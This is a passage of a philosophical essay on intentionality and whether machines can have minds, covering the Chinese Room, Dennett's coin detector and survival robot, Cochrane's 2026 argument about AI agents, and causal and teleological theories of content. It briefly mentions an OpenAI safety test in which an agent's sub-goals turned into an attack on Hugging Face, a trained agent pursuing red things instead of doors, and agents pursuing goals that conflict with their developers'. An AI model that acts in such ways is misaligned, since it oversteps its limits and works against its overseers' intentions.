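Sentences and pictures are about things but don't have minds, which counts against the claim that only minds have intentionality. The usual reply is that their intentionality is merely derived. The claim then becomes that only the mental has original intentionality, meaning intentionality that isn't derived. Oreffo defends this version, and holds that being mental may simply consist in having original intentionality.

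Crane's encyclopedia entry points out that the revised claim is hard to test. If we established that a computer had original intentionality, we would naturally say it had a mind, and it is hard to see what question would remain. The claim may therefore be true only because of how we use the words. To test it fairly, we should look for things that nobody would call minds but that seem to be about something without anyone having given them that meaning.

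Natural signs are one candidate for things that have intentionality without having minds. A compass carries information about the North Pole because a law connects the needle's position with the Pole's direction. Polar bears live near the Pole too, but no law keeps them there, and they could all leave without affecting the needle. So we can't infer from "The compass indicates where the Pole is" that it indicates where the polar bears are, even if the bears are at the Pole. Reports of what a compass indicates therefore pass Chisholm's substitution test, as reports of belief do, although they don't attribute a mind to anything.

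The resemblance to belief is limited because such instruments can't distinguish between things that are connected by law. A needle that indicates current, for example, also indicates voltage. A compass can't make mistakes of its own either. If we put a magnet beside it, the needle swings away from north, but we call the reading wrong only because we use compasses to find north. The needle still correctly indicates the magnetic field around it, on which its position depends by law.

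### Dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Fragile things tend to break when struck, and soluble things tend to dissolve in liquid. Philosophers call the breaking or dissolving the "manifestation" of the disposition. A glass that never breaks is still fragile, so its fragility seems to point to a manifestation that never happens. Since the glass would be fragile whether or not anyone interpreted it, we can't dismiss this apparent intentionality as derived.

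Martin and Pfeifer (1986), in *Intentionality and the non-psychological*, argued that physical dispositions pass all the standard tests for intentionality. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, found five tests in their examples and applied each to the same two sentences.

| Test | "Joe wants to eat an apple" | "The pane of glass is liable to break" |
|---|---|---|
| The object may never exist or occur | Joe may never eat an apple | The glass may never break |
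| A clause inside the sentence may be false | Passes if we say that Joe wants it to be true that he eats an apple | Passes only in the odd form "It is liable to be true that the glass breaks" |
| Swapping two names for one thing can make the sentence false | Joe may want the red apple on the left and not the apple Jane picked, though they are the same apple | No example found |
| We have to describe the state by what it is directed towards | Eating an apple | Breaking |
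| The object is indeterminate | Joe needn't want an apple of any particular size | The glass needn't be liable to break into any particular number of pieces |

The last test comes from Anscombe. Someone may mean to put a book down on a table without meaning to put it anywhere in particular, though it will end up in some particular place.

Martin and Pfeifer concluded that the tests are inadequate, because they offer "a quick road to panpsychism", the view that everything has a mind. Place preferred to keep the first, fourth and fifth tests and give up Brentano's thesis. He held that intentionality is the mark of the dispositional, whether the disposition is Joe's desire or the fragility of the glass. According to Oderberg, George Molnar also accepted physical intentionality, and added that minds differ from other things by also having consciousness and representation.

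Mumford (1999), in *Intentionality and the physical*, objects that talk of physical intentionality suggests panpsychism. Molnar replied that panpsychism follows only if nothing without a mind can be directed at anything, which is the point in dispute. Oderberg agrees, but thinks Molnar still has to explain what directedness is if it isn't aiming or striving. His own explanation is that a power is limited to certain outcomes, but the particular circumstances don't matter. Salt can dissolve in water but can't turn into gold there, and it makes no difference whether the water is in a glass or a bucket. This is clear enough, but directedness of this kind seems to have little to do with aboutness.

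For every test except the substitution test, Place found a version that the glass could pass. Martin and Pfeifer had offered an example with litmus paper. Suppose an acid was able to turn the paper into the only pink object in a certain place, and the only pink object there is also the only object there with a certain mass. It doesn't follow that the acid was able to turn the paper into the only object there with that mass. Place found their physical examples contrived. This one may only show how the words "able to" work, since substitution often fails in sentences about possibility.

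Place thought that substitution fails in sentences about people because we are reporting what they have said or would say. If he is right, the test doesn't cover the desires of animals and infants, who can't speak. Using it to deny that panes of glass have intentionality would mean denying that babies have it too.

Voltolini argues that dispositions lack aspectual shape even when we set language aside. Oedipus craves Jocasta but doesn't crave his mother, although they are the same woman. On Voltolini's account, Oedipus's thoughts have two objects that may turn out to be aspects of one person. Voltolini holds that dispositions have no such objects, for the reason he gave in discussing the metal pretzels.

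Oderberg shows that the test about non-existent objects is too weak. "It is possible that there are golden mountains" passes the test because it leaves open whether there are any, but it doesn't report anyone's state of mind. Reports of knowledge fail the test even though they do report a state of mind. Some dispositions also fail it. *Finality Revived* (2014), a handout for a talk, mentions mortality, whose manifestation is guaranteed because whatever is mortal will die.

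Crane excludes dispositions by requiring an intentional state to represent something. In *Reply to Nes*, Crane (2008) accepts that excluding them just because they aren't mental would be no progress, so he needs an independent reason to deny that they represent their manifestations. One such reason is that, on theories that base representation on causes, effects carry information about their causes and not the other way round. Breaking is an effect of fragility, so even these theories give no reason to think that fragility represents breaking.

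Beliefs can misrepresent, which separates them from the glass's fragility, as it did from the ball's magnetism. But this doesn't separate desires from fragility, because an unsatisfied desire isn't a mistake either. One difference is that Joe's desire works together with his beliefs. If he wrongly believes that the apples are in the cupboard, he will look there, whereas the glass has no states that could misdirect it in this way.

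This difference bears on the second premise of the argument against machine minds. An optimising process, like a fragile object, may tend towards an outcome it never reaches. If fragility isn't intentional, such a tendency isn't enough for intentionality. But critics of machine minds would still have to show that the process has no states that can be mistaken.

### Whether the mental needs a mark at all

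Richard Rorty doubted that mental states form a single category that a mark of the mental could identify. Pains and beliefs, he wrote, seem to have nothing in common except that we refuse to call them physical. Kathleen Wilkes similarly thought it improbable that a word covering both pains and thoughts about mathematics would pick out a natural kind. Noam Chomsky objects to the method. Scientists don't look for the true criterion of the electrical or the mark of the chemical, and he sees no more reason to look for a criterion of the mental.

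Crane answers that we already have some grasp of what a mind is, namely a point of view on the world, and that intentionality explains why we group pains and beliefs together. He admits this part of his case is speculative. It also depends on his account of pains and moods, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks some pains or moods aren't directed at anything.

Textor argues in *Brentano's Empiricism and the Philosophy of Intentionality* that Brentano never meant to define the mental. Textor reads the thesis as advice on how to notice, by introspection, what is distinctive about mental phenomena. This advice could help someone reflecting on their own mind, but nobody outside a computer can introspect its states.

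Chomsky's comparison gives psychologists a good reason not to wait for a definition. It is less helpful to someone who has to make a decision about a particular system. Little depends on whether we call a process chemical or electrical, but people decide how to treat a thing based on whether it has a mind, so they need some criterion for having one. If Rorty was right, they should ask narrower questions instead. To judge whether running a system in a certain way would be cruel, they should ask whether it can suffer. If they want to know whether its statements express beliefs, they should ask whether it has states that can be true or false, and intentionality matters to that question whether or not pains have it.

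## Telling original from derived intentionality

A newspaper's forecast of rain has only derived intentionality, and critics of machine minds often say the same of what computers produce. On their view, a chatbot's sentences may be about rain, but their aboutness comes from us. To assess this claim, we need to know what it takes for aboutness to "come from" somebody, since people also get many of their thoughts and desires from others.

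### Searle's and Haugeland's distinctions

John Searle sorts ascriptions of intentionality into three kinds, using thirst as his example. Someone who has drunk nothing all day is thirsty, and the thirst is directed at drinking regardless of what anyone else thinks. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence "J'ai soif" means "I am thirsty" only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. People also call a dry lawn thirsty, speaking as if it wanted water. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and doesn't count it as intentionality at all.

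Derived intentionality is easily confused with as-if intentionality. When a computer prints "It is raining", the sentence means that it is raining because English speakers use it that way. When we say that an automatic door "knows when to open", we are speaking metaphorically. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, suggests that we find such metaphors natural because our tools are extensions of our purposes. So a critic who says that a machine's states have derived intentionality accepts that they are about something, while a critic who says that they have only as-if intentionality does not.

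John Haugeland, another American philosopher, used a simpler division. Something has derived intentionality if it has intentionality only because something else that already had it conferred it. Any other intentionality is original. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) gives the example of an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device that people designed for their own use. If we put its text into a computer with a program that answers typed questions, naive users might think they were talking to somebody, but it would still be a tool. A chess computer seems more independent, because it has the goal of beating us and some of its states represent positions on the board. Many people feel that this intentionality is derived too. Dennett calls this reasoning persuasive but not really an argument. It doesn't explain why no artefact,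 however complicated, could have original intentionality.

Writers often use "original" and "intrinsic" interchangeably, but the words suggest different things. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings and its past. A boy's belief about his mother probably isn't intrinsically about her, because it wouldn't be about her if he had grown up with somebody else. Its aboutness can still be original, because nobody conferred it on the belief. Haugeland's distinction leaves open which things have original intentionality, and Dennett counts him as an ally against Searle.

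### The Chinese Room

Searle's best-known argument is meant to show that running a program never gives a machine intentionality of its own. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. People conclude that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that such a program literally understands the story.

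Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back when he receives certain others, and they identify each symbol only by its shape. Without his knowing it, the people outside call one batch a "story" and another "questions", and they call what he hands back "answers". He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside could tell his answers from those of a native speaker. We can set out the argument like this:

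1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man doesn't understand Chinese. To him, the symbols aren't about hamburgers or anything else.
4. So running the right program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's program, so he concludes that no program is sufficient by itself for intentionality. In his view, any meaning a computer's symbols have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. He also gives a more general version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his "derivation from axioms". In this version, programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone isn't enough for content, so programs aren't enough for minds.

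According to the systems reply, the second premise is false. The man is only one part of the system that runs the program. The whole system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do the calculations in his head, outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

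Some defenders of the reply say that the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle finds this absurd. The English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He thinks that by the same standard a stomach would understand things, because we can describe digestion as information processing.

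But the dispute is about whether the Chinese subsystem understands anything. The man would say that he doesn't understand Chinese whether or not another part of him did, because he is reporting what he understands as an English speaker. Searle makes a stronger point when he asks what reason we have to believe in a second subsystem that understands. If the only reason is that the answers are good, the systems reply assumes that good answers are enough for understanding. His example makes this assumption doubtful, but it doesn't show that nothing in the man understands Chinese.

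The robot reply offers a different explanation of what is missing, namely a connection between the symbols and hamburgers. If the computer controlled a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbols would have causal links to the things they stand for. Searle answers that this concedes his point, because it requires something beyond the program. He also imagines the man inside the robot. Some symbols now come from a camera and others move the robot's arms, but the man doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

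The concession is real, but it also limits what the argument can establish. Even if a program isn't enough for intentionality by itself, it doesn't follow that a computer running it has none when connected to cameras and motors. Putting the man inside the robot doesn't settle the matter, because he is again only a component.

A system can have intentionality without understanding a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions that a robot might have the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding any natural language. Such a robot would not understand Schank's stories, but some of its states would still be about things.

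Searle accepts that a machine could have a mind. He thinks that the brain is a machine whose causal powers produce intentionality, and that anything with equivalent powers would have intentionality too, even an artefact. His view therefore doesn't support rejecting machine minds just because people build machines. But he doesn't say what these powers are, so we can't inspect a computer to see whether it has them. He also connects intrinsic intentionality with consciousness, which raises separate questions.

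### The coin detector that moved to Panama

Dennett denies that there is any deep difference between original and derived intentionality. His example is the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine, which he calls a "two-bitser". A quarter normally puts the detector into a certain state, Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Certain slugs, which he calls K-objects, also put it into Q, and we call this a mistake. But K-objects cause Q as lawfully as quarters do. The state means "quarter" rather than "quarter or K-object" only because the people who design, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters.

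Now suppose somebody installs the detector in Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters between 1966 and 1984, and standard vending machines can't tell them apart. The detector goes into the same physical state when it accepts either coin. Although nothing inside it has changed, accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

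Dennett thinks the state's meaning when someone first inserts a quarter-balboa depends on how the detector got there. He agrees on this with Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who explains content by what things were selected to do. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the detector because it can detect quarter-balboas, its first response is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first response means nothing, but later ones will mean "quarter-balboa" once somebody has put it to use. A counter on the detector that still read 1,435,792 after ten years in the United States would make no difference.

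Searle can accept all this, because he doesn't think the detector has any intentionality of its own. He and Dennett disagree about whether people are different. Suppose we take Jones, who knows what horses look like, to a planet that has no horses but does have "schmorses", which only trained biologists with special equipment can distinguish from horses. When Jones sees a schmorse, does he mistakenly believe he is seeing a horse, or correctly believe he is seeing a schmorse? Believers in original intentionality think there is a fact about what he believes, even if nobody can find it out. Dennett thinks we should treat Jones as we treated the detector, and that there is no deeper fact about what he believes.

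Unlike the detector, Jones can compare what he thought with what he has learned. If a biologist told him about schmorses, he might say that he had been wrong, or that he had never meant to distinguish them from horses, though his answer might not settle what he believed at the time. A defender of original intentionality could cite this difference to resist the comparison. But it only shows that the detector is too simple, and a more complicated machine might be able to correct itself too.

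### The survival robot

Dennett next imagines a machine of this more complicated kind. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over four hundred years, and you can't rely on your distant descendants to care what happens to you. You could build a fixed installation in a good location, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can avoid danger and look for new energy sources. The fixed installation is roughly like a plant, and the robot is roughly like an animal.

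Since you will be asleep and can't foresee everything that will happen, the robot has to make its own decisions. It will probably meet other robots that compete with it for energy, so it needs to plan, judge when to cooperate and form new goals as circumstances change. Some of its projects may last a century. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon you for some other cause.

People who think that artefacts can have only derived intentionality will say that the robot still has no goals or beliefs of its own, because it exists only to serve your interests. Dennett replies that the same reasoning applies to us. Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, he describes organisms as survival machines for their genes, which take no more part in our decisions than the sleeper takes in the robot's. His argument is roughly as follows:

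1. If the robot's goals and beliefs are derived, this is because a process of design produced it to serve interests other than its own.
2. Natural selection produced us in a relevantly similar way, to preserve our genes.
3. So if the robot's goals and beliefs are derived, ours are derived too.

Dennett would rather conclude that derived beliefs and goals can be as real as any others than that nobody really believes or wants anything. If he is right, we can't deny that a machine has beliefs and goals merely because somebody designed it.

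### Whether natural selection can be a source

An obvious objection to the second premise is that natural selection has no intentions to pass on. The sleeper wants to wake up in 2401 and builds the robot for that purpose, whereas genes don't want anything. On Haugeland's definition, intentionality is derived only if it comes from something that already had it. If natural selection never had any, the intentionality it produced in us is original.

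Dennett answers that natural selection's purposes are as real as anyone's. He argues that we attribute purposes to both natural selection and people because doing so helps us explain and predict what we find. He calls this adopting the intentional stance. His answer will convince only those who already accept his account of what it is to have a purpose. Everyone else can reasonably say that the eye is useful for seeing without anyone having intended it.

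This objection helps critics of machine minds less than it seems to. It implies that a process with no intentions can produce creatures with original intentionality, and gradient descent has no intentions either. The engineers who use it do, but it can produce results none of them intended, as in the earlier example of an agent that seeks red things when its trainers wanted it to seek doors. Critics could reply that any human involvement makes the resulting intentionality derived. But people bred collies to herd sheep, and we don't usually conclude that a collie's urge to herd is the farmer's.

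Defenders of original intentionality also argue that derivation must stop somewhere. If everything with intentionality got it from something else that already had it, the chain of derivation would have to go in a circle or go back forever. They hold that neither is possible. Since some things do have intentionality, they conclude that some intentionality must be original.

This argument is valid, but it doesn't tell us where the chain stops. It might stop at human minds, at much simpler animals or at natural selection, if Dennett is right about its purposes. It might also have no exact stopping point. Every mammal seems to have had a mammal for a mother, yet there have been only finitely many mammals. Their ancestors became mammals by degrees, so we don't conclude that there are no mammals or look for the first one. Intentionality could have arisen in the same gradual way, a parallel Dennett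 has drawn elsewhere.

### Where aboutness came from, and whether it would last

People who call a state's intentionality "derived" may have either of two tests in mind. Intentionality is derived under the origin test if the state got its content from someone or something that already had intentionality. It is derived under the dependence test if the state would lose its content if everyone who interprets or uses the system vanished. When we apply the dependence test to a person, we have to imagine that only other people vanish, since people interpret themselves.

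The dependence test works better on new states than on existing ones. An undeciphered clay tablet may still mean something although nobody can read it, because of how its writers used the signs. The test should therefore ask whether anything would make a state correct or incorrect if it first occurred the day after everyone vanished.

| Case | Did its content come from others? | Would new states have content if the others vanished? |
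|---|---|---|
| The printed word "rain" | Yes, from speakers of English | No. A printer left running might make more copies, but nobody would be using them to say anything |
| A thermostat | Yes, if it has any content | Probably not. It would still respond to the temperature, but no temperature would be the right one |
| A trained network | Partly. People supplied the data and the score, but usually not the meanings of its inner states | Unclear, and the answer may differ for its outputs and its inner states |
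| A child whose parents taught her about rain | Partly. They taught her the word and some of what she believes | Yes. She could still wrongly believe that it was raining |

The thermostat is like the coin detector. We say it is wrong if a nearby lamp warms it and it responds as though the whole room were warm, but only because we want it to control the room's temperature. If nobody wanted that, we could equally well say it was responding correctly to the temperature of its own sensor.

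The two tests give different results for the child. Her parents may have taught her the word "rain" and told her that dark clouds bring it. If they vanished, she could still look at the clouds, expect rain and be wrong. So a thought learned from other people can still be one's own. One could object that her parents taught her a word but didn't give her the ability to think about the weather. That is probably true, but then the objection to machines should be that they lack this ability, not that their contents came from us.

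Even adults may not pass the dependence test completely. Tyler Burge, whom Dennett criticises, imagined a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. The patient is mistaken because doctors use "arthritis" only for diseases of the joints. Burge argued that if they had used the word more widely, the patient would have had a different belief, which might have been true. If Burge is right, some of our thoughts depend on how other people use words.

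A trained network is the hardest case. A language model's sentences resemble printed words, at least when considered apart from what produced them. But developers don't usually assign meanings to a network's inner states. They choose the data and the score, and researchers then have to investigate what the states represent, if anything. Suppose such a network went on steering a delivery robot through an empty city. One of its states normally occurs when there is a wall ahead, and when it occurs without a wall, the robot swerves anyway. This looks more like a mistake than anything the thermostat does, but whether it is one depends on whether the state means "wall", and we need a theory of what fixes content to settle that.

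The coin detector suggests that origin isn't decisive even for simple artefacts. Its American designers made it to detect quarters, but once Panamanians had put it to use, what its states meant depended on their intentions and no longer on the designers'. This shows that we can't work out what a machine's states mean now just by asking what its designers had in mind. It doesn't show that a machine's states could have content without anyone's intentions, since the content depended on somebody's intentions in both countries.

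### Cochrane's argument from borrowed goals

In November 2026 the philosopher Tom Cochrane applied Brentano's thesis to AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks partly by themselves. Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026) contains his argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. Every mental state is about something.
2. To perceive or think about something is to perform a task in order to achieve a goal, such as picking out some aspect of the world.
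3. So a system has mental states only if it has goals of its own.
4. Humans set the ultimate goals of AI agents, and any sub-goals that the agents form are meaningless apart from these.
5. So AI agents have no goals of their own, and therefore no mental states.

Cochrane compares an AI agent's sub-goals to moves in football. Running past a defender makes sense as a step towards scoring, and scoring makes sense only as part of the game. Without the larger goal, a player's movements are "merely activity". He accepts that AI agents can form complex and unexpected sub-goals, as they did when an OpenAI safety test turned into an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But he thinks the goals driving such activity still belong to the humans who program and instruct the agents.

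The second premise seems too strong. Cochrane knows that being about something is different from intending to act, but he thinks the two overlap because perceiving and thinking are things we do. This is plausible for looking for a friend in a crowd but less so for beliefs, because someone who is asleep can still believe that Paris is in France. And a man who feels a pain in a missing foot isn't trying to pick anything out. Cochrane could say that such states are connected with tasks the person performs at other times, but he would then have to explain the connection.

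The fourth premise combines a claim about where an AI agent's goals came from with a claim about whose goals they are now. Suppose Maya's parents bring her up to be a doctor. At thirty, she works hard at it, cares about her patients and would carry on if her parents died. The ambition is hers even though it came from them. We would have more reason to doubt this if she dropped it as soon as they stopped watching, or if it had no connection with anything else she wanted. Similarly, we can't settle whether an AI agent has a goal now just by showing that humans gave it that goal.

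A design specification doesn't always determine which goal a trained system ends up pursuing, as the agent that seeks red things illustrates. This counts against the sceptics about robots in *Machine Intentions*, who think that an artefact cannot act of its own accord, because its specification determines what it is for.

Cochrane has a good reply to the example of Maya. Her parents built on desires she already had for food, company and approval. An AI agent may have no such desires to build on. If so, Maya differs from the agent because she cares about things for herself, not just because other people gave the agent its goals.

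### Goals that come from staying alive

Cochrane traces this difference to life. People act for the sake of things they care about, as when a hungry person goes out to buy a sandwich. He thinks living things can generate their own goals because their mental activity develops out of the processes that keep rebuilding their bodies and keep them alive. He says AI agents are unlikely to care about anything independently because their activity isn't connected with life in this way.

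A bacterium, for example, is constantly breaking down and has to take in energy and materials to replace its parts. If it swims towards sugar, it can go on doing this, and if it swims into poison, it may die. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whether or not anyone takes an interest in it. A thermostat, by contrast, usually continues to exist whatever the temperature of the room.

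In *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?* (2026), the astrophysicist Adam Frank similarly holds that living things create and maintain themselves, and make their own goals and meaning. He draws on the neurobiologist Francisco Varela, who distinguished a logic of control from a logic of autonomy. Using the logic of control, we look at a system from outside, as an engineer would, and ask what it is made of and how its parts interact. We use the logic of autonomy when we treat the system as something that maintains itself and acts on its own behalf.

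These ideas are related to a wider research programme that emphasises the body's role in thought. But Dove (2021) points out in *Embodied Cognition* that researchers in this programme make many different claims about the body, some of them incompatible. Evidence that bodily movement affects how people think, for example, wouldn't show that goals come from staying alive.

Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, supports part of Cochrane's conclusion. He holds that organisms and AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers. But he thinks today's AI agents act only for purposes others have imposed on them, even when they pursue goals that conflict with what their developers wanted. He doesn't think that only organic things could have purposes of their own, and he sees "tiny hints" of AI systems moving in that direction. His view also leaves room for AI agents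 to have states that are about the world, since an agent could represent a wall correctly or incorrectly while acting for someone else's purpose.

A thing doesn't seem to have goals just because it maintains itself. A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to go on burning and draws in the oxygen it needs, but nobody thinks it wants oxygen. A defender of the theory could require something more, such as an ability to change what it does when conditions change. Bacteria have this ability and flames don't, but a machine could have it too.

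Some human goals are also hard to explain in this way, such as going on hunger strike or risking one's life for strangers. Cochrane claims only that our goals develop out of the processes that keep us alive, so he can allow that some of them now conflict with survival. But if a goal can be ours even when it no longer has anything to do with why we first had goals, it is less clear why a machine's goals must remain its makers' goals.

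*Biological agency* rejects the claim that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither their physiology and development nor natural selection can explain. It concludes that the claim is theoretically unsound and that current biology doesn't support it. Cochrane doesn't have to make this claim, because chemistry might fully explain how a bacterium comes to have goals. But then he can't deny that a machine has goals merely because engineers can explain how it works.

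Current language models don't maintain themselves as bacteria do. People supply their electricity and repair their computers. If having goals of one's own requires maintaining oneself, this dependence on people is a better reason to deny that the models have such goals than the fact that somebody trained them. Concluding that their states aren't about anything would also require Cochrane's second premise to be true.

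The survival robot is harder for him to deal with. It finds energy and avoids danger, and we can suppose that it also replaces its own worn parts. It therefore maintains itself much as an animal does, but the sleeper set its ultimate goal. Now suppose the capsule fails in 2150 and the sleeper dies, while the robot goes on looking for fuel. If its goals become its own at that moment, a goal can become a machine's own when nothing in the machine has changed except that the sleeper inside it has died. If they were its own before, a machine can have goals of its own even though somebody else gave them to it. If they still aren't its own, we need to know what the robot lacks, since it can no longer be acting for the sleeper.

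## Finding what a state is about from causes, history and use

Whether the delivery robot or the frog's fly detector has made a mistake depends on what its state is about. To work out what the state is about, we need a theory that starts from facts we can establish without already knowing the answer.

Philosophers call such a theory naturalistic. It can mention causes, laws, probabilities and evolutionary history, but not what anything means or what anyone believes. Paul Grice's account of meaning doesn't meet this condition. He held, roughly, that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect her audience by getting them to recognise that intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that this leaves the contents of the intention and the recognition unexplained.

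Each naturalistic theory can be thought of as a procedure. Its inputs are physical facts about a state, such as what causes it, what it causes and why the system has it. Its output is either the state's content or a finding that it has none. The theory must also allow for states that are mistaken, since the capacity to misrepresent is one of the marks of intentionality.

### Causes alone

Suppose Judy and Trudy are identical twins. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like Trudy, and it would still be of Judy if it were too blurred to look like either. It is a photograph of Judy, it seems, because she was the one in front of the camera. In 1977 Dennis Stampe used reasoning like this to argue that what a representation is about depends on its causes, not on what it resembles.

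The simplest causal theory is that a state represents Fs if and only if it is always caused by Fs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. Cats usually cause beliefs of this type, but not always, so on this theory the belief can't represent cats. It has to represent something like "cats or small foxes", which makes Joan's belief true. The same thing happens with every cause that we would like to call a source of error. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, because the theory gives us "this or that" where we expected "this".

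Besides a fox in poor light, a question about what kind of animal Fido is or a dose of LSD can cause a person to think of a dog. Whenever the sight of a dog causes the thought, a pattern of light on the retina causes it too. A causal theory has to pick out the dog from all these causes without assuming that the thought is about dogs.

### Dretske's condition

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from information, which he thinks exists whether or not anyone interprets it. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

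P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left only if, given the reading, the probability that there is some is 1. The connection must also be lawful, which is why the compass carries no information about polar bears.

Dretske has three reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that s is F and 0.91 probable that s is G would carry both pieces of information. But it might not carry the information that s is both F and G, which would have a probability of only about 0.83 if the two were independent. Information could also get lost in copying, because two steps that each have a probability of 0.91 can have a combined probability below 0.9. Finally, if we draw a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red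 balls and 6 white ones, we don't know that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that we have the information that it is.

We can now apply the condition to a fly detector. Suppose it fires for 90 flies and 10 bees, that these proportions are stable, and that nothing else ever sets it off. Then:

P(fly | firing) = 90/100 = 0.9

P(fly or bee | firing) = 100/100 = 1

So the firing carries the information that there is a fly or a bee, but not that there is a fly. When a bee sets off the detector, this information is correct. If falling seeds sometimes set it off too, the information is that there is a fly, a bee or a seed. The firing would therefore never count as a mistake, whatever caused it.

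In *Probability and information*, Suppes thought Dretske was wrong to require a probability of 1. If we required only 0.9, the detector would carry the information "fly" and be wrong one time in ten. But it would also carry the information "fly or bee", so we would still need a reason to say that its state is about flies rather than about flies or bees.

Dretske held that there is no false information, so he didn't think that information alone could explain belief. He explained error by saying that a type of state can acquire the role of carrying certain information and then fail to carry it on some occasion. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it for that, even if one patch is in the wrong place. Similarly, adults teach a child what a bird is by showing her birds and other things and correcting her answers, until something in her head responds to the information that a thing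 is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she has a false belief.

Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning stops and mistakes begin. He also asked why we shouldn't say that the child learned to detect birds or aeroplanes, since an aeroplane would have set off the same state if one had appeared during the lessons. If we answer that her teachers meant to teach her about birds, we are explaining the content of her state by the content of theirs. Dretske could reply instead that correction would have changed her response, whatever the teachers had in mind, but this wouldn't help with confusions that nobody would have noticed.

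### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution is that some causal connections depend on others. A symbol means "dog", he proposed, if it satisfies three conditions:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the symbol to occur.
2. Anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, but dogs don't cause it only because other things do.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and isn't just a matter of which connection came first.

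Foxes, for example, make us think of dogs only because we mistake them for dogs. If dogs no longer caused the thought, foxes wouldn't either. But if foxes changed so that nobody confused them with dogs, dogs would still cause it. So the thought is about dogs, and it is a mistake when a fox causes it. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's experiments, in which a bell came to make a dog salivate because food already did, even though salivating doesn't mean "food".

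The frog's detector is harder to fit into this pattern. If either flies or bees turned white and stopped setting it off, the other would still do so. Neither connection depends on the other, because both depend on the detector's response to small, dark, moving things. The procedure therefore seems to give "small dark moving thing" as the content, which would mean that responding to a bee isn't a mistake.

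The main objection to Fodor's theory is that we have no explanation of why these dependencies would hold. A thought about dogs involves neurons firing, and many things can make neurons fire, so it is unclear why foxes should be able to do it only because dogs can. Fodor can't answer that the firing means "dog" and foxes look like dogs, because the theory is supposed to explain meaning by dependence. A well-placed electrode could also make the neurons fire even if dogs never did, so the second condition may rarely or never hold. Fodor could insist that the dependence fixes the content whatever explains it, but we would still need a reason to believe the dependence exists.

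### Functions and the producer–consumer theory

Another way to distinguish mistakes from correct responses is to ask what a state is for. On the selected-effects account, the function of a part is whatever earlier parts of that kind did that led selection to preserve them. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, and a person's gland keeps this function even if damage stops it from secreting any. An effect can be a function even if it is rare, as fertilising eggs is the function of sperm although nearly all sperm die without doing so.

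Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain content in terms of such functions. In Dretske's 1986 version, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. His test case was a marine bacterium that needs to avoid oxygen. It contains tiny magnets that guide it towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it upwards to its death. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Selection favoured the magnets because they indicated the mud by indicating the field, so Dretske couldn't say that this was clearly an error.

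Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though partly in ways that point towards a better theory. Ruth Millikan relies much less on correlation. She holds that a representation always comes between a producer and a consumer, which selection or learning has fitted to work together. When a beaver splashes its tail on the water, for example, nearby beavers dive for cover. The beaver that splashes is the producer and the others are the consumers. To find out what the splash means, we take three steps:

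1. Identify what the consumers' response is for, which here is escaping danger.
2. Look at the past occasions on which this response helped beavers to survive and reproduce.
3. Ask what the splash had to correspond to on those occasions for the response to help in the way it did.

The answer is danger at that place and time, because without danger the beavers that dived only wasted energy. This procedure allows for error, even frequent error. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the vervet monkeys' alarm calls for eagles. Looking up for no reason wastes little of a monkey's time, but missing an eagle may get it killed. So the call could be useful, and could mean "eagle", even if it was usually false.

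Millikan's procedure also works for signals that have never occurred before. The length and direction of a honeybee's dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, and the same rule gives a new dance its content. But she doesn't think everything with a function has content, since hearts have functions but aren't about anything.

### What the frog's detector represents

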